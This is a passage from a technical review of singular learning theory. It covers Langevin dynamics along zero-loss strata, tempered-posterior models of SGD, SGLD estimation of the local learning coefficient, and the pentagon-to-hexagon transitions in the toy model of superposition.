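The result most closely tied to singular learning theory comes from Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*. The loss V can be any analytic function with minimum value zero, so its minima can cross, branch and vary in degeneracy. The noise is much simpler than in the theorem of Li and colleagues, because it is equally strong in every direction and at every point. The process is

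dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where β is one over the learning rate. It starts on the zero-loss set, and when β is large it can't move far from that set. What remains to determine is how it moves along it.

Each point of the zero-loss set has a local learning coefficient λ and a multiplicity m. Larsson groups the points that share the same pair (λ, m) into a stratum. Only finitely many pairs occur in a bounded region. A stratum is deeper than another if its λ is smaller, or if λ is equal and m is larger. The volume of near-optimal parameters shrinks more slowly around the deeper stratum.

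The loss V = x₁⁴x₂², the earlier example w₁²w₂⁴ with the two parameters swapped, shows how the process moves between strata. It is zero on both axes. On the horizontal axis away from the origin, λ = 1/2. On the vertical axis away from the origin, the loss behaves like x₁⁴, so λ = 1/4. The origin also has λ = 1/4, and since m = 1 everywhere, it belongs to the same stratum as the rest of the vertical axis.

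Suppose the process starts on the horizontal axis at a positive x₁. When β is large, x₂ fluctuates quickly while x₁ changes slowly. With x₁ held fixed, x₂ settles to a density proportional to exp(−βx₁⁴x₂²). This is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2βx₁⁴), so the average of βV is 1/2 whatever the value of x₁. The drift of x₁ is −β·4x₁³x₂², which equals −(4/x₁)·βV and therefore averages −2/x₁. To a good approximation,

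dx₁ = −(2/x₁) dt + √2 dB.

The pull towards the origin is 2 at a distance of 1, 20 at a distance of 0.1, and 200 at a distance of 0.01. It arises because the strip of low loss around the axis widens in proportion to 1/x₁², and random motion tends to drift towards the wider part. Under this equation, the process starting from x₁ = 1 reaches the origin in an average time of 1/2, or 5,000 SGD steps at η = 0.01 if the gradient noise has variance 2 in each direction.

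On the vertical axis, the average of βV is 1/4 and the drift is −1/(2x₂), a pull weak enough for the process to pass through the origin and continue along the axis. In the limit of large β, the process never returns to the horizontal axis, so the stratum with λ = 1/4 absorbs it. For the plain cross x₁²x₂², the drift on each axis is −1/x and the process stops at the centre. The centre is the deeper stratum because m is 2 there, although λ is the same as on the axes.

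In the general case, Larsson describes the process by its Dirichlet form, which assigns to each test function f the integral of |∇f|²·exp(−βV). When multiplied by β^λ·(log β)^(1−m), the form converges on each stratum to one that describes random motion within that stratum. This motion can leave the stratum only by reaching a deeper one or the edge of the region. This suggests that the process moves into deeper and deeper strata until it reaches the deepest one it can without leaving the zero-loss set.

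Larsson does not prove that the process converges to this limit, or that the motions on separate strata join into a single process. The calculation with the two axes is also heuristic. The absorption occurs only in the limit. At a finite β, a process confined to a bounded region has a long-run density proportional to exp(−βV), so it occasionally returns to the horizontal axis. The long-run weights of two strata then differ by a factor of roughly β raised to the difference in λ. Ignoring constant factors, at β = 100 a difference of 1/4 gives a factor of about 3, and a difference of 3 gives a factor of a million.

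In that ratio, 1/η takes the place of n in the posterior odds. Watanabe's theorem describes the population loss as the number of examples grows, whereas Larsson's describes the empirical loss on a fixed set of examples as the learning rate shrinks. Larsson leaves the connection between them as an open problem. The connection matters for safety because movement along the zero-loss set can change what a network does on new inputs without raising its training loss. A network could have a low λ for the empirical loss partly because it can change in many such ways. The same networks might rank differently by λ for the population loss, which takes those inputs into account.

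Two extensions make the theorem somewhat more realistic. It also covers connected sets of local minima that lie above the lowest loss, and it still holds with weight decay, which steadily pulls all parameters towards zero. Weight decay adds a drift but does not alter the strata.

### A steady state for slow diffusion

*Almost Bayesian*, by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, starts from the observation that late in training, network weights tend to cover a distance proportional to t^α in time t, with α below 1/2. This is slower than Brownian motion, for which the exponent is 1/2, and physicists call it sub-diffusion. The paper compares it with diffusion through a porous material, where obstacles slow the particles down, and uses λ to measure how much room there is.

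Let p(w, t) be the density of the weights over many runs. Noise moves probability from dense places to sparse ones, giving a flow of −D∇p, where D is a diffusion coefficient. The gradient moves probability downhill, giving a flow of −γp∇L, where γ is a constant set by the learning rate. In a steady state with no circulating flow, the two cancel:

D∇p = −γp∇L.

Dividing by D and p shows that the gradient of log p is −(γ/D)∇L. If D is constant, it follows that

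p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D).

The paper prints the gradient term with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that sign would favour high losses. To produce sub-diffusion, the paper replaces the ordinary time derivative of p with a fractional one, which depends on the whole history of p. The fractional derivative is zero for a distribution that no longer changes, so the replacement does not affect the steady state.

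With γ = 1, p is the likelihood exp(−n·L) raised to the power 1/(nD), which is a tempered posterior with a flat prior. The learning coefficient enters through the formula

D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ).

Here ξ is the length over which the model averages out fine detail, and the spectral dimension dₛ describes how quickly a run explores new volume.

The derivation works only on a region where D is constant, which according to the paper means that λ is roughly constant there. The formula therefore compares only parameters with the same λ and can't show whether training favours a lower one. Each region also has its own normalising constant, which the derivation doesn't determine. If runs never cross between two regions, each region's share of the runs depends only on how many entered it.

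If runs do cross, the same equation gives the relative density along a path from one region to the other, but the result differs from the posterior. For example, suppose two regions fit equally well, with D = 1 in the first and D = 2 in the second, and are separated by a barrier of height h with γh = 10. Climbing out of the first region lowers log p by 10, and descending into the second raises it by 5, so the density is about 150 times lower at the bottom of the second region than at the bottom of the first. The posterior with a flat prior gives both points the same density, because it depends on the loss at each point and not on the barrier between them.

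The step from SGD's actual noise to a single number D also has a gap. Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume noise proportional to the curvature matrix and prove that, for a small enough learning rate or a large enough batch, its covariance comes arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity. But the noise goes to zero in that limit. A covariance of 0.001 in one direction and 0 in another is within 0.001 of a multiple of the identity, yet there is still no noise in the second direction. Noise proportional to curvature is zero in flat directions, which are the directions that make a model singular.

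The experiments measured how far the weights of several networks moved over time. The language models had finished training on simple stories and continued for another 1,000 steps. The vision models ran for 2,000 steps of SGD after fine-tuning with another optimiser.

| Model | Estimated λ | Spectral dimension dₛ | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
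| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

A power law explained at least 98 per cent of the variance in every case, and dₛ was never larger than λ, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory less than it seems to, because the paper calculates dₛ by multiplying a fitted α by 2λ, so dₛ is at most λ whenever α is at most 1/2, whatever the value of λ. The measurements confirm sub-diffusion but don't test how it relates to λ. The vision models barely moved, since an exponent of 0.004 means that displacement grows by about 3 per cent between the first step and the two-thousandth.

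Fifty training runs of one network on handwritten digits differed only in their initial weights. Their estimated λ ranged from 18.4 to 23.8, and their spectral dimensions ranged from slightly below zero to 15.5. Two runs with similar λ can therefore have very different values of D, so λ alone doesn't determine the tempering.

In a separate experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with the posterior directly. They trained a small network from 500 random starting points on 512 examples of the toy problem of separating two interlocking half-moons. The endpoints tended to have lower estimated λ. They then grouped the solutions into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the SGD endpoints with its share of samples from SGLD. One cluster had a larger share under SGD than under SGLD. After correction by the tempering formula with ξ = 0.5, the two sets of shares almost coincided,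 with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between distributions) of 0.009.

That number overstates the agreement, because ξ was chosen to make the theory fit the SGD results. SGLD was also started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ, and run with a learning rate of 0.00001, so its samples may partly reflect where it began. The paper describes D as higher where λ is lower, but its formula implies that only if ξ is above 1. At the fitted value, ξ = 0.5, the relation is reversed. The derivation also applies only inside one region, so it doesn't cover comparing shares of clusters. Later work with larger samples of networks gives a better test of the comparison.

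### Conditions outside these theorems

The most important omission is noise that varies with the parameters. Li and colleagues allow such noise, but not when λ differs between minima. Larsson allows λ to differ, but writes that the methods do not immediately extend to noise shaped by the curvature.

The example x₁⁴x₂² shows how much this could matter. Away from the origin, the horizontal axis is a smooth line of minima, so the theorem of Li and colleagues applies there. Under label noise, the jitter in x₂ has a variance of 1/(2β) at every x₁, because both the noise and the restoring force weaken as the curvature falls. The average drift of x₁ is then −2x₁³, compared with −2/x₁ under equal noise in all directions. The run still moves towards the stratum with lower λ, but slows as it approaches and never arrives. Starting from x₁ = 1 with η = 0.01, it takes about 250,000 steps to reach x₁ =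 0.1 and about 25 million to reach x₁ = 0.01. Larsson's process reaches the origin after 5,000 steps on average. A guarantee that relied on absorption into the deepest stratum would therefore depend heavily on the form of the noise.

**Momentum and Adam.** Mandt and colleagues cover momentum only for a bowl-shaped loss. None of the four results covers Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, which scales each parameter's step using a running average of its squared gradients. *Almost Bayesian* lists this as a limitation. When its experiments continued training TinyStories-1M with Adam, the exponent was 0.57 and dₛ exceeded λ, contrary to the prediction. In its tests on handwritten digits, the final λ averaged 3.1 with Adam and 12.5 with SGD, although the networks trained with Adam were less accurate (90.4 per cent compared with 94.1). The results varied widely between settings.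 Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that Adam in effect changes the geometry of parameter space, so a coefficient suited to SGD no longer describes how Adam moves.

Larsson's process moves within a connected set of minima that it already occupies, and the drift found by Li and colleagues stays within one basin. If the intended solution and a harmful one lie in separate basins, these theorems describe what happens after a run has entered one of them. The random starting point and early training determine which basin the run enters. Mandt and colleagues say that their assumptions often fail in this early phase, and that it is hard to say anything general about it.

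The half-moon networks trained for 800 steps (200 passes over four batches) at a learning rate of 0.01, but the drift described by Li and colleagues needs on the order of 10,000 steps at that rate. Hennick and De Baerdemacker don't establish how long SGD takes to reach their steady state. They add that label noise might keep probability circulating indefinitely, in which case the two flows would never cancel and the formula would not hold.

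Larsson says that networks with non-analytic units would need a separate theory. These include networks that use the common ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs. This may be a smaller problem for language models, since Levine notes that modern transformers often use smooth units.

Some recent work follows the path of training without assuming that it reaches a steady state. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) concerns equations for the moments of SGD, such as its mean and variance, at a finite step size. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) studies models that compute each coefficient of a linear function as a product of parameters, one per layer. Earlier work showed which exact fit continuous gradient descent reaches, and this paper extends those results to gradient descent with finite steps and to SGD.

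In the more general deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together, gradient descent from small initial weights passes a sequence of saddle points, where the loss is flat to first order but can still fall in some direction. It learns the singular values of the target matrix in order from largest to smallest. Levine gives the equation for each one in a two-layer network, da/dt = 2a(s − a) in suitable units, where a is the learned value and s the target. If the targets are 1 and 0.5 and both learned values start at 0.001, then at time 4.5 the network has learned 89 per cent of the larger value and 15 per cent of the smaller. Stopping there gives a simpler function than full training would, and the example involves no noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) says it is unclear whether the randomness of SGD is crucial to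 its inductive bias or only reduces the computation needed.

The learning coefficient can't yet describe training near a saddle. Some parameters there have a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume of parameters with loss less than ε above the saddle's doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. The usual definition needs the exponent at which this volume shrinks, so it doesn't apply. Levine lists finding a suitable replacement and computing it for deep linear networks as an open problem.

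## Measuring the learning coefficient in trained networks

To compare the solutions SGD reaches with those where the posterior puts most of its probability, researchers need a value of λ for each. Nobody has calculated λ exactly for a deep nonlinear network, so researchers estimate it, usually with a method that Lau and colleagues introduced. Researchers using this method sample parameters near the trained weights w* and measure how much higher the loss is on average than at w*. If it is only slightly higher, many nearby parameters are almost as good as w*, and λ is low.

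### From the volume law to an estimate

Suppose that the volume of near-optimal parameters around w* follows V(ε) = c·ε^λ. The parameters with excess loss close to ε then have a volume proportional to ε^(λ−1). In a tempered posterior, which multiplies the weight of the data by a factor β, each of them has weight exp(−nβε). The average excess loss is therefore

∫ ε^λ·exp(−nβε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1)·exp(−nβε) dε = λ/(nβ),

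and multiplying it by nβ gives λ. This leads to the estimator

λ̂ = nβ·(average sampled loss − loss at w*).

For the loss w², the tempered posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is also 1/(2nβ), so λ̂ is 1/2, which is the correct value.

Lau and colleagues set the inverse temperature β to 1/log n. Watanabe proved that with this choice the estimate is correct on average as n goes to infinity. The total loss on the n examples then exceeds its value at w* by λ/β = λ·log n on average. This is the complexity term in the free energy, so an average over samples can replace the integral. But the random error shrinks very slowly. It is √(λ/(2·log n)) times a random factor. For λ = 50, the square root is 1.5 at 100,000 examples and 1.3 at a million.

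The sampler is SGLD, which is SGD with added Gaussian noise and a restraint:

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss on a small batch of examples.
3. Replace w with w − (s/2)·(nβg + γ(w − w*)) + √s·ξ, where s is the step size and ξ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, discard the early samples, and average the losses of the rest.
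5. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The term γ(w − w*) pulls the sampler back toward w*. It replaces the small ball in the definition of the local learning coefficient, because confining a sampler to a ball is difficult. Lau and colleagues conjecture that this term gives the same coefficient as the ball under suitable conditions on γ.

With 100,000 examples, log n is 11.5, β is 0.087 and nβ is 8,686. If the loss at w* is 0.1000 and the average sampled loss is 0.1060, then λ̂ = 8,686 × 0.0060, or about 52. An error of 0.001 in either loss would change λ̂ by about 9.

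### Checks against exact values

The largest networks with known learning coefficients are deep linear networks. They compute only linear functions, but the geometry of their parameters is complicated. Aoyagi (2024) derived an exact formula for λ. If every layer has width 100 and the target matrix has rank 20, the formula gives 5,000 for one layer of weights, 4,200 for two, 3,800 for four and 3,600 for eight. Half the parameter count, which is the value λ would take in a regular model, rises from 5,000 to 40,000 over the same range.

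Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks of six sizes and compared λ̂ with Aoyagi's values:

| Parameters (order of magnitude) | Training examples | Sampling steps | Step size | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99 |
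| 10 million | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 93 |
| 100 million | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 54 |

The estimates tracked the exact values across the whole range, both at a known optimum and at weights found by SGD. The SGD result matters because real users have only weights of that kind. Lau and colleagues plot the relative errors but don't give a summary number. Some chains diverged numerically and produced no estimate.

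These networks are an easy case. The training data came from a linear network of the same kind, which guarantees relatively finite variance, and the advice on choosing the sampler's settings came largely from experience with deep linear networks. Aoyagi's value is the global coefficient, the smallest among all the perfect solutions, whereas the estimate describes the neighbourhood of one of them. Lau and colleagues expect the two values to be close but don't know that they are.

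To compare solutions, an estimator must distinguish two points in the same network, which is harder than ranking networks of very different sizes. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a benchmark for this that generates points with different known learning coefficients in a single deep linear network. They tested five samplers on models of up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that scales each parameter's step by a running average of its squared gradients, as the optimiser RMSProp does.

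The evidence for nonlinear networks is more indirect. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) compares SGLD with a slower sampler on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The slower sampler uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. The two gave almost identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This is good evidence that using small batches added little error in that network, but the comparison can't reveal an error common to both samplers. Furman and Lau also rescaled the weights of a ReLU network across eight orders of magnitude without changing its function, and λ̂ stayed the same once they had adjusted the sampler's step sizes to match. They add that accuracy on nonlinear networks can't be settled until mathematicians derive more exact values.

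*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives bounds for networks with one hidden layer and analytic activation functions, at certain singular solutions that an earlier formula couldn't handle. Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. The budget is the number of input weights of the unneeded hidden units, and the demand is their number of output weights. Each item bought adds 1/2 to the bound, and the prices are the orders of the nonzero terms in the activation function's power series.

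For example, take a network with one input, one output and three tanh units, and a target function that is zero everywhere. The upper bound on λ is half the number of terms that can be counted from the series for tanh, where a fraction of a term is allowed. In this network, the count can be at most 3, and the orders of the counted terms can add up to at most 3. The series has one term each of order 1, 3, 5 and so on. Counting the order-1 term in full leaves 2, which is enough for two thirds of the order-3 term. The count is therefore 5/3, so λ is at most half of that, or about 0.83. A regular model with the same six parameters would have λ = 3.

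With one input, the upper bound equals the learning coefficient in the cases where earlier work had found the coefficient. With two or more inputs, the bound can be higher than the coefficient. An estimate well above the bound would reveal a faulty sampler, but an estimate below it could still be wrong.

### How the settings affect the answer

Consider a single direction in which the loss rises as c·w². Its exact contribution to λ is 1/2 for any positive c. With the spring included and a long enough chain, its contribution to λ̂ is instead

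nβc/(2nβc + γ).

With nβ = 8,686 and c = 0.0001, this is 0.32 if γ = 1 and 0.009 if γ = 100. The spring therefore suppresses the contribution to λ̂ from directions whose curvature is small compared with γ/(nβ). A real network may have many such directions, in which case λ̂ depends on γ at least as much as on any exact exponent. Because λ̂ is measured at finite tolerance, Vaintrob's objection to limits at zero tolerance applies less to it, but it is also not quite the quantity in Watanabe's theorem.

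The step size s introduces a different error. The total pull towards w* in that direction is a = 2nβc + γ. A finite step makes the sampled variance too large by a factor of 1/(1 − sa/4), which is an 11 per cent overestimate when sa = 0.4. The chain diverges at sa = 4. Reaching equilibrium takes on the order of 1/(sa) steps, so if s is too small, the sampler doesn't get far enough from w* and λ̂ comes out too low. The same step size applies in every direction, so steep directions limit it and shallow directions then need very long chains.

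These errors may partly explain why Lau and colleagues estimated λ at only about 1,000 for a network with 1.9 million parameters that classifies handwritten digits. They used 60,000 examples, chains of 400 steps, a step size of 0.00001 and γ = 100. With those settings, a direction in which the loss rises as 0.01·w² contributes only about 0.15 to the estimate by the end of the chain, although its exact contribution is 1/2. The figure of 1,000 is therefore unreliable, but the true coefficient is probably still far below half the parameter count.

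Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases and a chain long enough for the sampled loss to stop rising. They also calculate how often a self-correcting sampler would accept the same steps, and aim for a rate of 90 to 95 per cent. A lower rate is a sign of numerical error and means the steps should be smaller (this advice is reversed in the paper).

No theorem guarantees that SGLD converges in networks like these. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and that deep linear networks violate this assumption. Their loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, where N is the number of layers. Earlier work shows that a simpler sampler that doesn't use minibatches diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly.

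A one-parameter example suggests why the method can work anyway. If the loss is w⁴, nβ = 8,686 and s = 10⁻⁷, a step pushes the sampler outwards only when |w| exceeds 34, whereas |w| is typically around 0.07. A chain of practical length would essentially never reach the region where the sampler diverges. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

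### Unfinished training and noisy losses

The estimator assumes that w* is a local minimum. If the loss at w* is above the minimum of its basin, the sampler drifts toward lower loss, and λ̂ is too low by roughly nβ times the difference. In the example with λ̂ = 52, if the checkpoint's loss was only 0.001 above the minimum, the estimate should have been 61. If the difference is large enough, the estimate becomes negative. A stronger pull toward w* or a shorter chain can prevent this, but either one also makes the sampler explore less of the neighbourhood.

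*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that when the loss is linear with gradient g, the standard estimate of the learning coefficient is exactly −(nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ. With nβ = 8,686 and γ = 1, a gradient of length 0.0005 produces an estimate of −19, even though there is no minimum nearby.

Imai's alternative does not use the loss at w*. Under the volume law, the variance of the sampled loss is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² also gives λ. But the loss on a small batch is a noisy version of the full loss, and the noise adds to the variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 would add 75 to the estimate when nβ is 8,686. Cai evaluates the loss on several batches at each sampled parameter, measures how much the losses differ, and subtracts that part of the variance.

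In five training runs on handwritten digits, this correction reversed the apparent trend. The uncorrected variance fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The corrected estimate reached a low point in mid-training and then rose. At epoch 40, the correction removed 77.5 per cent of the raw variance. It doesn't fix errors that arise when the sampler visits the wrong parameters, or errors caused by slopes. On Cai's straight slope, the variance method returns +19 instead of −19. An estimate from the middle of training may therefore reflect how much further the network has to train as well as how degenerate its current solution is.

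Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, avoids sampling by examining one degenerate direction at a time. If the loss along a direction grows as t^(2k) at distance t, that direction by itself has a coefficient of 1/(2k). To estimate k, the method moves the weights along the direction and measures how quickly the network's output distribution changes. The squared rate of change grows as t^(2(k−1)), so doubling the distance multiplies it by 4 when k = 2 and by 16 when k = 3. In one transformer block where k should be 2, Shirodkar measured 1.95. A scan along a single weight's axis gave 1.26, because training had left the degenerate direction at an angle to the axes.

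This method needs a clearly formed degenerate direction, and standard optimisers sometimes leave the degeneracy too diffuse to measure. It also doesn't give λ for the whole network without further work. The coefficients of independent directions add, so w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ has λ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. But when the directions are multiplied together, as in w₁²w₂⁴, only the smallest coefficient counts. Shirodkar presents the method as a complement to sampling, which gives one overall number but doesn't locate the degeneracy in the network.

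### Image classifiers and language models

Without exact values, researchers mostly compare estimates made with identical settings. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of zero. A loss near zero also limits a possible bias in λ̂, which could come out too low if noisier training left the loss further above its minimum.

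They also trained ten copies of a small transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with 3.4 million parameters and two layers of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The ten estimates were close together and equal to a small fraction of the parameter count. This agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable but doesn't establish its absolute value. They set β to 1/log 100, or 0.22, whereas the rule 1/log n gives about 0.065 for the 5 million training sequences.

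Hoogland and colleagues (2025) estimated λ throughout the training of transformers. They used changes in the estimate to divide training into stages, then compared these stages with changes in the models' behavior. According to Kurumadani, many of the stages coincided with interpretable changes in the models' internal computation and outputs. Lau and colleagues report that an earlier version of the work used λ̂ to detect transitions in the development of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to improve its later predictions.

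Changes in λ̂ are less likely to be sampling artefacts if they coincide with changes in the model's behaviour. This is still only a correlation in time, however. A language model's behaviour changes in many ways during training, so a stage boundary in the λ̂ curve may fall near one of these changes by chance.

A learning coefficient for the whole network can't show which part of it changed. Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced refined local learning coefficients, which are computed over only a chosen subset of the weights. For an attention head, the sampler varies that head's weights and holds the others at their trained values. A low coefficient means that the head's weights can change considerably without raising the loss. Wang and colleagues used these coefficients to track how attention heads differentiated and specialised during training.

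Refined coefficients don't generally add up to the coefficient of the whole network. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴ at the origin, fixing either parameter at zero keeps the loss at zero for every value of the other, so both refined coefficients are 0, but the full coefficient is 1/4. A refined coefficient measures how freely a component can vary with the rest of the network held fixed, so it can change because another component changed.

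### The scale reached so far

Hitchcock and Hoogland report applications of learning coefficient estimation to language models with up to 100 million parameters, while widely used systems have billions. The only networks of that size with known exact learning coefficients are linear, so nobody has checked an estimate for a language model that large against a known value.

Individual estimates take fairly little compute. An SGLD step takes about as much as an SGD step, and each deep linear network took less than 15 minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. It took about 30 minutes on an A100 to train the 3.4-million-parameter language model and estimate its coefficient once. The ResNet18 experiments used 287 processor-hours for 208 runs.

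Tracking λ̂ during training takes much more compute. In the ResNet18 runs that varied the learning rate, Lau and colleagues ran a chain of 3,000 sampling steps after every 1,000 training steps, with batches four times as large. The measurements therefore processed 12 times as many examples as training. Larger deep linear networks also needed smaller steps and longer chains. A developer could reduce the compute by measuring only a few checkpoints, but a safety argument that compares several candidate solutions would need a reliable estimate for each.

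### What curves of the estimate leave open

During training, λ̂ often rises as the loss falls, which resembles the posterior's switch to a more complex solution as data accumulate. Furman and Lau found this pattern in a deep linear network trained from small initial weights, using a modified version of the estimator. Each time the loss dropped, λ̂ rose as the network moved from one saddle point to another of higher rank. They could confirm these moves independently because the rank of a linear network can be measured directly.

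But gradient descent passes through such saddles even without noise, so λ̂ can rise during training that involves no sampling or comparison of volumes. The number of training examples also stays fixed during a run, whereas a Bayesian phase transition happens as that number grows. The same caution applies to λ̂ curves from the toy model of superposition.

The curve describes the solutions a run visited. Testing whether λ influenced which solution the run reached also requires the coefficients of solutions it could have reached but didn't, and a count of how often repeated runs end at each solution.

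Interventions can come closer to testing whether SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used quantities sampled from the local posterior to choose which training tokens to emphasise in a language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that helps the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Giving certain tokens more weight made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. This shows that the local posterior contains useful information about how SGD will respond to data. However, emphasising relevant examples would probably speed up learning under many training rules, including ones with no preference for low λ. Wang and Murfet count the result as further evidence that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, but they call that correspondence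 "a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

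## Experiments where lower loss costs higher complexity

In a very small network, researchers can list the solutions that a training run might reach and sample the posterior over all of them, which is impossible in a large network. Chen and colleagues ran the founding test of this kind in 2023 on the toy model of superposition, the 18-parameter network whose pentagon and hexagon solutions were described earlier. They compared the solutions that SGD passes through during training with those that dominate the posterior as the number of examples grows.

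### Polygons in a small network

The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero, compresses them into two numbers and tries to reconstruct the original six. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions to hold them. The weights form a matrix W with two rows and six columns, so each feature has an arrow in the plane. With six biases b, the output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

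If feature j has the value x, output i is the dot product of arrows i and j, multiplied by x, plus the bias bᵢ, or zero if that sum is negative. Output j should be x and the other five should be zero. Six arrows in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so some features interfere, and negative biases reduce the interference. In the hexagon, for example, neighbouring arrows have a dot product of 0.87, and a bias of −0.62 limits the unwanted output to 0.25.

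Chen and colleagues proved that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss, meaning that the gradient there is zero. For three of them, they also derived λ exactly:

| Solution | Treatment of the sixth feature | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | output is always 0 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | output is always 1/12, the feature's average value | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | has its own arrow | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

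Most of the pentagon's loss comes from the feature it does not represent. That feature is active one time in six, and x² averages 1/3 when it is active, so it adds about 1/6 × 1/3 = 0.0556 to the loss.

Near these three solutions, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so the hexagon has 17 such directions and λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also change slightly without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7. They can't in the 5⁺-gon, because its sixth bias must be exactly 1/12 and its sixth arrow exactly zero.

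### Checking the predicted switch

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior to find out which polygon it favours. They used a standard Gaussian prior, with ten datasets for each n and six sampling chains per dataset. They classified every sample by the number of corners in the outline of its arrows and the number of positive biases. In these samples, the favoured polygon switched from pentagon to hexagon at 600 to 700 examples, as reported earlier.

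The matching prediction of 601 examples is the solution of

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.75.

The 2.75 is the difference between the prior's contributions for the hexagon and the pentagon. Each contribution is half the sum of the squared parameters, which is 6.38 for the hexagon and 3.62 for the pentagon.

The agreement with the samples is weaker than it looks, because the calculation omits a factor of ½. The paper defines the probability of an example as proportional to exp(−½·error²), so only half the squared error should count in the free energy. The losses in the table are full squared errors, as the pentagon's 0.0556 confirms. Restoring the ½ halves the left side of the equation and roughly doubles the predicted n:

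| Loss term | Without constants | With the prior's constant |
|---|---|---|
| n × squared error | 445 | 601 |
| n × half the squared error | 1,010 | 1,317 |

The paper's description of the sampling includes the ½ in the likelihood. If the code also included it, a switch at 650 examples would require a constant of about −3.0 instead of +2.75.

Such a constant is possible because the prior's density at each polygon is only one contribution to it. Others depend on how steeply the loss rises around the polygon and how far the pentagon's unused arrow can move. Chen and colleagues assume that the prior's contribution is the largest, and acknowledge that these terms are poorly understood. The 2.75 is an upper limit on the prior's contribution, since the pentagon's unused bias can be any negative number and one further from zero would raise the 3.62.

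Changing the constant by one moves the predicted switch by about 55 examples without the ½ and about 110 with it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the loss and λ mainly determine the switch but that the constants can matter significantly. Here, uncertainty about the constants other than the prior's could account for a factor of two. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction and rough scale of the switch, but the close match at 601 is probably partly luck.

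The test also covers a narrow range of sample sizes. Below 400 examples, many samples no longer resemble any known polygon. At 4,000 examples, most chains stay near the first polygon they find, so the sampler fails at the larger sample sizes, where the asymptotic formula should be most accurate. A version with five features gave some further support. The posterior switched from the square to the pentagon. As predicted, a square with one positive bias never dominated, even though its loss is lower than the plain square's.

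### Opposing staircases

For the SGD runs, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 training examples and started close to a square by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to its parameters. They trained for 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps, with batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They chose this starting point so that the runs would pass through high-loss solutions early, where transitions are easier to observe.

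Some squares have dead corners, whose biases are so negative that the output is always zero, and some have positive biases for features that they leave out. One typical run started at a square with one dead corner and two positive biases, moved to a square with no dead corners and one positive bias, and then became a pentagon. The loss stayed almost level near each polygon and then dropped quickly. The estimated learning coefficient, λ̂, jumped at every drop. Chen and colleagues call the two curves opposing staircases, because the loss goes down in steps while λ̂ goes up.

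Most of these runs never left their first plateau. An appendix shows the seven runs with transitions from 30 random seeds. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. The plateaus again matched the known polygons, and plateaus with lower loss had higher λ̂. The estimate λ̂ was negative for the most degenerate squares. Since λ itself cannot be negative, only the order of the estimates is informative.

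Neubauer and Assis report that they reproduced the paper's results before extending the experiments to less sparse inputs. According to a reply to a reader of *Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition*, an informal account of the same model, the sequence of stages is robust, and training that starts from the same kind of square should go similarly. The sequence is therefore probably repeatable, but from a starting point that researchers selected.

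### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

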